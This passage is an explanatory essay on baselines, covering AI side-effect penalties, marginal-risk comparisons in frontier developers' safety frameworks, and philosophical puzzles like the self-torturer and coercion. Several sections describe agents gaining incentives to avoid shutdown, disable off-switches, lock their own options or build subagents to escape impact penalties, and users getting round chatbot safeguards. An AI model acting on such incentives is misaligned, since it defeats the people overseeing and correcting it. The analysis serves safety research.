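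Another suggestion in the comments on Krakovna's post was to compare both options with the present state, since killing someone is a bigger change than braking. Turner replied that this would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could keep running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change.

Chaotic environments cause another problem, which Lindner and colleagues note affects both inaction baselines. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air, which may change the weather weeks later. If the penalty includes such changes, almost every action is heavily penalized and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty weight until the agent moves, the agent may also cause serious harm. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories, an idea that goes back to Armstrong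 and Levinstein. As of 2021, they knew of no side-effect penalty that did this.

### Paying to have fewer options

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its own later choices. In 2020, Armstrong argued that side-effect penalties can make agents time-inconsistent.

A robot has to walk eight squares east to a blue button. Its side goal under AUP is to reach a red button three squares south of the midpoint of the route. Each position has a score of 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of moves the robot needs to reach the red button from there. The penalty for each move is how much it changes the score, up or down, compared with staying put. The robot starts seven moves from the red button, comes within three and finishes seven away again. Its score rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls back, so the penalties add up to 0.50.

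Suppose the robot can first lock its controls so that it can't move south for twelve turns. It would then need at least fifteen turns to reach the red button, three of them after the lock opens. Its score drops to 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21, which gives it a penalty of 0.27. The walk adds no further penalty, because from any point on the route the robot could get back to the midpoint before the lock opens, and would have to wait there anyway. The lock reduces its total penalty by 0.23 points, so the robot would sacrifice up to that many points to get one, even though it never planned to go south.

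The other two baselines don't remove this incentive. With the starting-state or initial inaction baseline, the comparison robot always stands seven moves from the red button. The real robot loses about 0.94 points for being closer than that during its walk. It could avoid the whole penalty with a device that always kept the red button exactly seven turns away.

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, considered whether the penalty is time-inconsistent because the stepwise baseline resets at every step. He concluded that the inconsistency comes from the deviation measure, when that measure depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions. Counting trees doesn't depend on that. An agent that has locked away its own axe gets the same penalty for a missing tree as one that hasn't, so it gains nothing by locking the axe away.

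One reply is that AUP gives the agent an ordinary reward that depends on the state of the world, and agents that maximize such a reward are normally time-consistent. The inconsistency appears only if we treat the lock as a change to the agent instead of a change to the world. Armstrong accepts the formal point. We can describe the locked robot as an unrestricted robot in a state where the command "south" no longer works. But the robot still has the same reason to put itself in that state, so its behaviour doesn't change.

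Another reply is that giving up options is sometimes good, since a designer might be glad if an agent kept only the abilities it needed for its task. But the lock in this example cuts the penalty by nearly half without changing the robot's route or its effect on the world, so a low penalty is poor evidence of a small effect.

A larger loophole is for the agent to build a second agent, called a subagent. Naiff and Goel explain that penalties like AUP measure what the first agent can achieve, so it could leave the work to a subagent outside its control, if the subagent is easy to build. They report that this avoids penalties for gaining abilities but not for losing them. However, a decrease-only penalty lets the agent gain power and, in the earlier gridworld tests, disable its off-switch. A penalty on the state of the world, such as the number of trees, still applies when a subagent cuts the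 trees down.

### Rewarding the finished state

To stop bad offsetting under the initial inaction baseline, Vika recommends rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, instead of once when it finishes the task.

In the vase example, suppose the agent earns 2 points for every step with an intact vase, instead of a single reward, and still loses 1 point a step as a penalty. If it keeps the vase safe for the remaining eighteen steps, it earns 36 points and loses 18, for a net gain of 18. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after four steps, the net gain is only 4. The agent still closes the door on its way to the shop, because an open door isn't part of the task.

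The argument for this approach is that a designer should at least be able to specify what the agent is supposed to do, even if nobody can list everything it should avoid. Lindner and colleagues doubt that it solves the problem, for these reasons:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore harmful side effects of the finished state.
- Many tasks have no finished state. An agent may instead collect rewards at various points as it works.
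- The agent keeps earning after it has completed the task, so it has an incentive to avoid shutdown.

The last objection is the most worrying. If the agent earns 2 points a step for the intact vase and the penalty takes away 1, it gains 1 point a step and loses 10 points if someone switches it off ten steps early. The designer has removed its reason to break the vase but given it a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues also argue that in all but simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence that makes the task worth doing. The agent may then undo the consequences that the designer forgot.

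They suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave alone anything the graph marks as a consequence of reaching the goal, but could undo its other effects. It would keep the vase off the belt and close the door. This needs an accurate graph and a task with a clear goal, and they leave tasks without a clear goal as an open problem.

The initial inaction baseline is also harder to compute because the agent has to know how many steps have passed since it began, whereas the stepwise baseline needs only the previous state. Vika proposes either drawing one baseline state at random from the imagined history of inaction, or applying a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing. The single penalty requires a complete model of the environment, while inaction rollouts require only predictions of what happens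 when the agent does nothing.

### Resetting the baseline

If the designer can't change the task reward, Krakovna suggests a hybrid of the two inaction baselines, in which the imagined inaction restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the vase is off the belt in the comparison world too, so the agent has nothing to offset. On the trip to the shop, the agent gets no reward until it arrives, so the comparison still starts from the house with its door closed, and the agent closes the door.

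The hybrid still needs rollouts at each reset and at the end to catch delayed harm. It also assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer doesn't add small rewards for progress. If the agent in the wood earns a reward for every tree, the baseline resets after each one and the hybrid becomes the stepwise baseline. The summed penalty would still count all fifty trees, but the agent would again never exceed a step limit of 0.02.

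Naiff and Goel discuss a different compromise, in which the agent plans a limited number of steps and compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent can then undo recent effects, such as the open door, without trying to reverse old ones. They worry that reversing old changes could do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on those changes. But the agent still has no reason to avoid harm that occurs after the period ends.

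The length of the period also matters for gradual damage. With periods of ten steps and a limit of 0.02, the agent in the wood could fell two trees in each period without exceeding the limit. It would take 500 steps to clear the wood this way, compared with 50 steps to fell half of it at one tree a step.

### Language models and human ratings

Naiff and Goel also consider letting a model learn from people what counts as a large impact. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Naiff and Goel suggest that people could rate the impact of a model's actions in the same way. They see an early version of this in ChatGPT, where refusing to answer acts as the no-op. They warn that a model might learn to manipulate such a check, and note that users had already found many ways around ChatGPT's safeguards.

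Human raters also need a baseline, because they have to compare the result with something. Suppose a language-model agent deletes one file with each of fifty commands. A rater who looks at each command separately sees one missing file each time, as with the stepwise baseline. A rater who compares the final folder with a copy saved at the start sees all fifty, but may also blame the agent for files that a colleague deleted in the meantime. To tell the agent's deletions from the colleague's, the rater needs a record of who deleted what.

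## What happens when a new AI model's risk is compared with existing models?

A company that is deciding whether to release a new AI model also has to choose a baseline. Someone might use the model to help make a biological weapon, for example, but people could already get some help from textbooks, search engines and older models. Marginal risk is the risk that the new model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Absolute risk is the total. If R is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, then:

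marginal risk = R(world with the new model) − R(baseline world)

The answer depends on what the baseline world contains. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe several baselines in use:

- a world in which the user has no AI model
- the models available at an earlier date, such as 2023
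- the developer's own previous model
- a competitor's model

Evaluators also compare models with human performance on the same tasks.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines for marginal risk into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a riskier one. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which type they meant. They warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe enough while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to specify their baseline and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high.

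### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, the chance of a certain kind of attack would be 1.0% a year without AI. Developers A and B take turns releasing models, starting with A, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points to that chance. A rule allows any release that leaves the risk no more than 0.3 percentage points above the baseline.

| Release | Chance of attack | Rise over no AI | Rise over the models available after release 2 | Rise over the developer's previous model | Rise over the riskiest existing model |
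| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (A) | 1.6% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 (B) | 1.8% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 (B) | 3.0% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Ten releases together triple the risk, but all ten pass if developers compare each one with the riskiest existing model. If developers compare each release with their own previous model instead, A's release 3 fails. That is a little unfair to A, because half of the 0.4-point increase came from the model B released in between.

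A test against a no-AI baseline would block release 2, which takes the rise to 0.4 points. But if B releases it anyway, the same test would then block an equivalent model from A, even if A's model gave attackers no help they couldn't already get from B's.

A stricter limit wouldn't help if developers released smaller upgrades more often, according to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the number of developers also matters. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. A limit on the rate of increase would address the smaller steps, but the post's author hadn't seen anyone propose one.

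A commenter replied that adding up the developers' risks can overstate the total. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to control it. The risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds only 2.9 points because catastrophe was already likely without it. The author accepted the correction, though adding up works better when the risks are small. The example also shows why a small marginal risk is poor reassurance by itself, since it can mean that the existing risk is already high.

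A moving baseline can keep risk from rising with each release. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In the invented example, the risk triples because the rule allows an increase with every release, whereas GAMAB would allow none. But GAMAB limits only how dangerous each system is, so total harm can still grow if there are more systems or more people use them.

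### What developers' frameworks allowed in 2025

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published a safety framework, a policy for identifying dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards those capabilities require. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

| Developer and date of framework | What the developer compares its model with | Consequence |
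| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that has passed, or will soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer that releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if this didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, but would say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer |
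| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | The model counts as "critical" only if the threat scenario would not occur in that world |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download | Microsoft considers the extra capability in its risk assessment |
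| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | A model reaches the threshold only if it gives "material uplift" beyond these |

The six policies differ a lot. Amazon's policy doesn't mention competitors' models, though "existing tools" might include them. OpenAI attached the most conditions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they would lower safeguards in response to a competitor.

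Three of the developers had moved towards this approach. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks and added one in 2025. Google DeepMind later removed a line making its adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but kept the clause about security levels.

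*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that Microsoft's risk assessment depends on other companies' risk tolerance. If a competitor releases a dangerous open-weight model, a similar Microsoft model adds less to what is available, so it looks safer.

Taken literally, Meta's definition can exclude every model that makes an attack possible. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and either would be enough for an attacker. The attack would still occur if only one of the models existed, so neither is critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

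This is the two-fires problem that Perry discussed, in which either fire alone would have destroyed the house. In a similar example from Williams and colleagues, a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

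### When would lower safeguards leave total risk unchanged?

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model has none. To rely on this argument, a developer has to show that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

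Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. To assess a competitor's model, a developer may have to rely on public claims, which can exaggerate what the model does. The competitor may also keep some of its safeguards secret. Competitive pressure encourages a developer to overrate the other model's capabilities and underrate its safeguards, and either mistake will lead the developer to lower its own safeguards when it shouldn't.

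Suppose the developer gets these assessments right. Whether total risk stays the same then depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list conditions that would have to hold:

- Attackers know about the competitor's unguarded model. They may not, especially if information about its dangerous capabilities isn't public.
- Attackers can easily switch to it. Switching is probably cheap in most cases, but an open-weight model can be hard to set up and run.
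- Attackers gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths.

Suppose 30 out of 100 would-be attackers know how to get and run the unguarded model, and the other 70 only know how to use a popular chatbot. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because an unguarded equivalent exists, the number of attackers who can get help rises from 30 to 100.

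The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second company that drops its safeguards adds to that harm by exposing its own users, even if the first company has already dropped its safeguards.

Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing models may be weakest as an approach for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two independent models with that risk have a combined chance of almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact, for example by exchanging code, and become harder to control than any of them alone.

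The argument therefore works well only in a fairly narrow case, where well-informed attackers can already use an equally capable, unguarded model without much trouble and would gain nothing from a second one.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Developers could all weaken their safeguards at once. Suppose five developers each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases a similar model that blocks only 50%. The five could all drop to 60% and still be more protective than the sixth, but the share of dangerous requests they let through would rise from 1% to 40%. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's wouldn't prevent this. Its separate condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent it, provided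 OpenAI assesses the risk correctly.

Safeguards could also weaken a little at a time. One developer goes from 99% to 98% because the extra risk is small, another matches it, and someone later goes to 97% for the same reason. No single decision looks serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six developers in the table, calls this gradual growth of total risk "risk creep" in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It resembles biocreep in drug trials, except that the baseline is the latest model rather than the latest approved drug. Risk creep can also happen without anyone weakening a safeguard, because each new model can add a little capability.

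Williams and colleagues think both sudden collapse and gradual erosion are plausible without a regulator. Gradual erosion may go unnoticed. The public might react quickly to a sudden collapse, but it would be hard to get any developer to hold out while its competitors cut corners.

Open-weight models make a post-AI baseline harder to bring back down. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or add safeguards to it later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also point out that users can remove such a model's safeguards, so they recommend assessing what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do after further training. If a later developer uses the model as a baseline, the modified version is the relevant one.

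### The case for marginal risk

Despite these problems, Williams and colleagues call marginal risk a generally sensible approach. They object to using competitors as the baseline. Absolute risk is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, but a comparison can be informative without such an estimate. For example, researchers could give one group of people a new model and another group only existing tools, then see which group does better at a relevant task. Finding that the two groups do equally well would also be useful.

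Measuring marginal risk also helps direct effort towards safeguards that make a difference. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argue that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible. They recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below.

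Under this scheme, the same model might need intensive testing if released this year but only light measures in two years' time, even though it would be no less dangerous in itself. This makes sense if everyone can already get the same help elsewhere, but less so if the closed models have good safeguards, because an open-weight model that only matches their capabilities could still give attackers something new. Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also warn that small increases over successive releases can compound, and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed where the threshold should be.

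The Frontier Model Forum also argues that a developer that sticks to a fixed 2023 standard could fall behind competitors with fewer safeguards, and may not be able to keep to the standard unless the whole industry does. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a fixed standard doesn't account for. These are good reasons to look at the present situation before choosing safeguards, but it's still possible to keep measuring from 2023.

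### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Williams and colleagues had reviewed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, says the company had previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. That description leaves out the exception Anthropic had allowed itself since 2024. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

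Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still addresses absolute risk, but mainly by requiring Anthropic to report it. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that analyses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards. The company must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the February version already required an assessment of both overall and marginal risk.

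If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it would add little to that risk, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Normally, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

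These rules make it harder to hide a rising total behind a series of small increases, but they don't set a level at which the increases must stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it at least matches their safeguards. Neither commitment applies when some competitors are careless and Anthropic has no significant lead, though it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

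The policy also contains some fixed baselines. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, at least as robust as the first version. For help with developing new weapons, the policy's example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Whether a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research can depend on whether progress is compared with a historical or a no-AI baseline. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast as it was before AI contributed significantly to the research. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate by now, but AI tools have doubled it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without those tools, but no faster than it was in the past. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count this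 as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating.

### The EU Code's reference models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and colleagues think the Code allows developers to compare their models with open models when they choose security measures, such as protection against theft. They find it less clear whether developers may do the same for other safeguards.

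The Code lets a developer skip the independent outside evaluation it otherwise calls for if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur, and must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

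On a plain reading, these conditions don't prevent a model cleared by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one. Minor increases in risk could therefore add up along a chain of models, as they did with the diagnostic software that Feng and colleagues simulated. As a safeguard, a newer model can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment and its own risks were found acceptable, not merely close to those of its predecessor. How well this works depends on how strictly developers define "acceptable". A developer could avoid the chain by always comparing new models with the same older model.

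### Has a moving baseline led to a measured rise in risk?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that shifting baselines may allow absolute risk to rise undetected. It lists as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that captures its accumulation across the industry. Williams et al. and the Frontier Model Forum also describe risk creep as a possibility. None of the three presents a measured rise in risk and traces it to a moving baseline.

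The lack of a demonstrated case in which a moving baseline let total risk rise is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. To demonstrate one, someone would have to estimate total risk at two dates by the same method, then show that a fixed baseline would have stopped some of the releases responsible for the rise. Total risk is hard to estimate, which is a main reason developers use marginal risk.

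Repeating the same experiment would be more practical. With every major release, researchers could give one group the new model and another group only 2023-level tools, and set both the same tasks. The results would show whether the gap between the groups was growing, but not how likely a catastrophe was.

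## What are the arguments for measuring from a fixed past?

A moving baseline can hide a large loss, but people could address that without measuring from the past, by setting a floor or starting a running total today. The case for a fixed past therefore rests on separate arguments about the size of the total loss, what people are entitled to, and the incentives of whoever is doing the taking.

### The argument from the total

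1. Some total losses are unacceptable.
2. A rule that compares each step only with the state just before it can permit such a loss.
3. So an adequate rule needs some limit that doesn't move as the steps go by.

In the hedge example, someone could blame the result on the neighbour's greed or the owner's forgetfulness. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, devised a case with neither. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down.

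Neighbouring settings feel the same to the self-torturer, so he appears to have what the reprint, *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), calls a "clear and repeatable reason" to turn the dial up each week. If he does this for 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

The self-torturer doesn't have shifting baseline syndrome. At the start of each week he can try out all the settings, including 0, so he knows exactly what he has given up. Better memory or records wouldn't help him. His preferences are intransitive, meaning that he prefers each setting to the one before it, yet prefers the first to the last.

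Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution and similar harms in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). She argues that people can destroy their environment even when their interests don't conflict, because a single person or a united group can do so by following informed and understandable preferences. On Sainte-Marie, a fisher had little reason to stay home while others kept fishing. On Andreou's account, giving the whole fishery to one owner might not save it if that owner judged each boatload separately.

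Some total losses can be clearly unacceptable even if the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable losses is blurred. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, point out that a self-torturer who had to choose one setting out of the whole range would never choose the last. The boundary is hard to locate because if losing 4 m is too much, then losing 3.99 m presumably is too, and so on down to nothing. This is a form of the sorites, the old paradox in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's problem is more than a sorites. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, finds their argument ineffective, but there can be clear cases on either side of the boundary even if Elson is right.

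Another objection is that a careful step-by-step rule wouldn't permit the loss. Suppose the self-torturer would pay slightly more than $10 million to return to 0. Then avoiding the pain is worth more than $10,000 per step to him on average, so he must be underestimating the harm of some steps.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest how the self-torturer could find the extra pain. He tries the settings in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time, and otherwise call them "moderately painful". Some neighbouring settings must differ like this, because the first and last settings feel so different. The records would give him evidence of extra pain that he can't detect by comparing two neighbouring settings directly.

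Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels at the moment. They also describe a smoker who isn't undercounting anything. Suppose each cigarette has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer. Someone who smokes 20 a day for forty years smokes 292,000 cigarettes and has about a 95% chance of getting cancer. The example assumes that every cigarette gives the same pleasure for the same risk, though in real life the first few might give more pleasure. A rule applied to one cigarette at a time must then allow all of them or none, yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

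Even where charging the right price for each step would solve the problem, someone has to consider the total to set that price. A 10 cm strip of land might be worth almost nothing to its owner, but losing 3 m leaves no room for a shed. Nobody would think to charge the neighbour a thirtieth of the shed's value for each strip without considering the whole 3 m.

### Where should the self-torturer stop?

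Quinn argues that the self-torturer should pick an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains why this conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. If he plans to stop at setting 25, he will still prefer 26 when he reaches 25, and he can still choose it. According to the standard theory, he shouldn't pass up something he prefers all things considered.

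Tenenbaum and Raffman also doubt that he has to keep to the plan. If he stops at 26 instead, he has more money and feels no different, so it's hard to see what he did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that he should stick to the plan, because someone who abandons it can expect to slide all the way to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop earlier, because the last setting is plainly unacceptable.

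Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular afternoon's work is necessary for finishing the book, but someone who never works on it won't finish. Such a project requires the writer to do enough work overall, and permits them to write on a given afternoon even if they would rather read the newspaper. Similarly, the self-torturer has the projects of making enough money and living relatively free of pain. He must stop at a point that is acceptable for both, but he can choose which. If he never stops, his choices are irrational as a whole, even though no single choice is.

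In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore likewise accepts, for the sake of argument, that going up always satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that going up sometimes fails another necessary condition. So Quinn, Portmore, and Tenenbaum and Raffman all reject the idea that he should simply compare each setting with the next, but they disagree about whether he needs a definite limit.

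A public rule probably does need a fixed limit. Tenenbaum and Raffman's self-torturer makes every choice himself, but a village may elect a new council every few years. A council that relaxes a 1 m cap to 1.1 m can't ensure that the next council stops there, so Bratman's slide seems much more likely here. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) observes that the reasons for choosing an approximate number are often too vague to rule out a small increase or decrease. Each council could therefore find the next small change harmless. Keeping the first limit in force prevents the slide, even if a slightly different number would have been just as good.

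### A floor or a historical baseline?

So far, the argument supports a fixed limit, but that limit could be a floor set without reference to the past. For example, the self-torturer could refuse to go beyond moderate pain. Someone who had been in moderate pain since birth would have just as much reason to avoid anything worse.

The two kinds of limit protect different people. Suppose one village sets a floor of 12 m, and another forbids any plot to lose more than 1 m from its original width:

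| Plot | Floor of 12 m | Cap of 1 m on total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originally 20 m, now 16 m | passes | fails |
| Originally 16 m, now 16 m | passes | passes |
| Originally 12.5 m, now 11.9 m | fails | passes |
| Originally 11 m, now 11 m | fails | passes |
| Now 16 m, original width unknown | passes | nobody can tell |

The floor protects owners with little land, including those who never had more, but it doesn't protect the first 8 m of a 20 m plot. The cap protects whatever people started with, so the differences between large and tiny plots remain.

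If the village is worried about the total loss because of how much land it leaves the owner, a floor is enough. For example, an owner who needs 18 m for an orchard could have a floor of 18 m. A historical baseline is necessary only if losing 4 m is bad even when the remaining 16 m is plenty, and the argument from the total gives no reason to think so.

The past can still help people set a floor. If nobody knows how small a fish stock can get before it collapses, a size at which it thrived for a century is a safer floor than an untested one. The past size is then evidence of what the fish need, and better biological knowledge could replace it.

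Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a case where a floor works badly. Barry's chronic back pain is now as bad as the pain at a setting where a self-torturer might stop. Trustworthy researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel. It seems fine for him to accept. A floor at his present level of pain would forbid the injection, while a cap on the total harm from injections would allow it, because he hasn't had any yet.

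But Barry's reason for accepting has more to do with the future than the past, since he knows he won't get a second offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he could reasonably refuse if scientists all over his university were running similar experiments. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets the previous steps and has no reason to expect more. He seems rational each time he turns the dial, even if he ends up in agony. A record of the past would be useful to him mainly as a sign that another offer is probably coming.

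### The argument from entitlement

A floor would let the neighbour keep 3 m of someone else's land as long as the owner had enough left. Many people would object that the land wasn't the neighbour's to take. Their argument is:

1. Whether a change makes someone better or worse off, in the sense that matters, depends on what they are entitled to.
2. A person who repeats a wrong often enough can make it the normal course of events.
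3. Repeating a wrong shouldn't improve the wrongdoer's position.
4. So the baseline shouldn't move to include wrongs just because they have become normal.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an example in his 1969 essay on coercion. An owner regularly beats his slave, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing today. This is an offer of a benefit if we compare it with what normally happens, but a threat to beat the slave unless he obeys if we compare it with what ought to happen.

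Nozick concludes that the owner's proposal is a threat. When the normal and morally expected courses of events differ, he uses the one the recipient prefers as the baseline, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all. If the normal course were the baseline, the owner could turn a threat into an offer by having beaten the slave often enough before.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that theories of coercion need a baseline when they focus on the person who gives in, because they have to tell threats from offers. Setting a very high price for a book that someone desperately wants isn't coercion. When a robber demands a passer-by's wallet, the baseline could be that she expects to keep her money, wants to keep it or has a right to keep it. In an ordinary robbery, the demand counts as a threat under all three. But if a man robs her every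 Friday, she will stop expecting to keep her money on Fridays, though she will still have a right to it.

A weakness of Nozick's 1969 test is that it relies on the victim's preferences, which can adapt to mistreatment. If the slave grew so used to the beatings that he preferred life as it is, the test would use the normal course of events as the baseline, and the owner's proposal would count as an offer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick based the baseline on prior rights, which don't change when someone gets used to having them violated.

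A baseline of rights brings in disputes about rights, though. If an employer offers a very low wage to someone with no other prospects, two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the offer is coercive, because they disagree about what workers are entitled to. What normally happens is an easier baseline to use, because anyone can observe it, but it favors a side that has made things normal by force, as the slave's owner did.

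Harry Frankfurt had a different objection to using the normal and expected course of events as a baseline. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), he thought that such a baseline is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred what the handout calls a subtraction baseline, which, roughly, leaves the proposer's own part out of the comparison. Without the owner, nobody would beat the slave, so the owner is making a threat.

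The merchant's case also counts against measuring every loss from the past, because his customers have lost the old price but were never entitled to it.

The slave case doesn't require a past baseline either. If the slave was born into slavery and his owner has beaten him for as long as he can remember, a day without a beating is a gain compared with any earlier time in his life. But everyone has a right not to be beaten, whatever has happened to them before. This right sets a floor, so nobody needs to know the slave's history to know that beating him violates it.

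With land, however, the owner's right to the strip that the neighbour took comes from how the owner got it, for instance by buying it, rather than from a general right to a plot 20 m wide. Nobody can settle that claim without knowing the plot's history.

We might have to go back further than the original survey. If the owner's grandfather had moved the hedge 2 m the other way the year before the survey, fixing the baseline at 20 m would protect an earlier encroachment. The argument from entitlement supports measuring from a date when people rightfully held what they had, and an old date only roughly approximates that. Old claims can also weaken as circumstances change, as the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues.

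### The argument from incentives

This argument doesn't depend on who deserves what:

1. People who can profit from taking something are likely to take it.
2. If whatever they take becomes part of the new starting point, they keep the profit.
3. So, to discourage taking, the baseline should stay where it was before the taking began.

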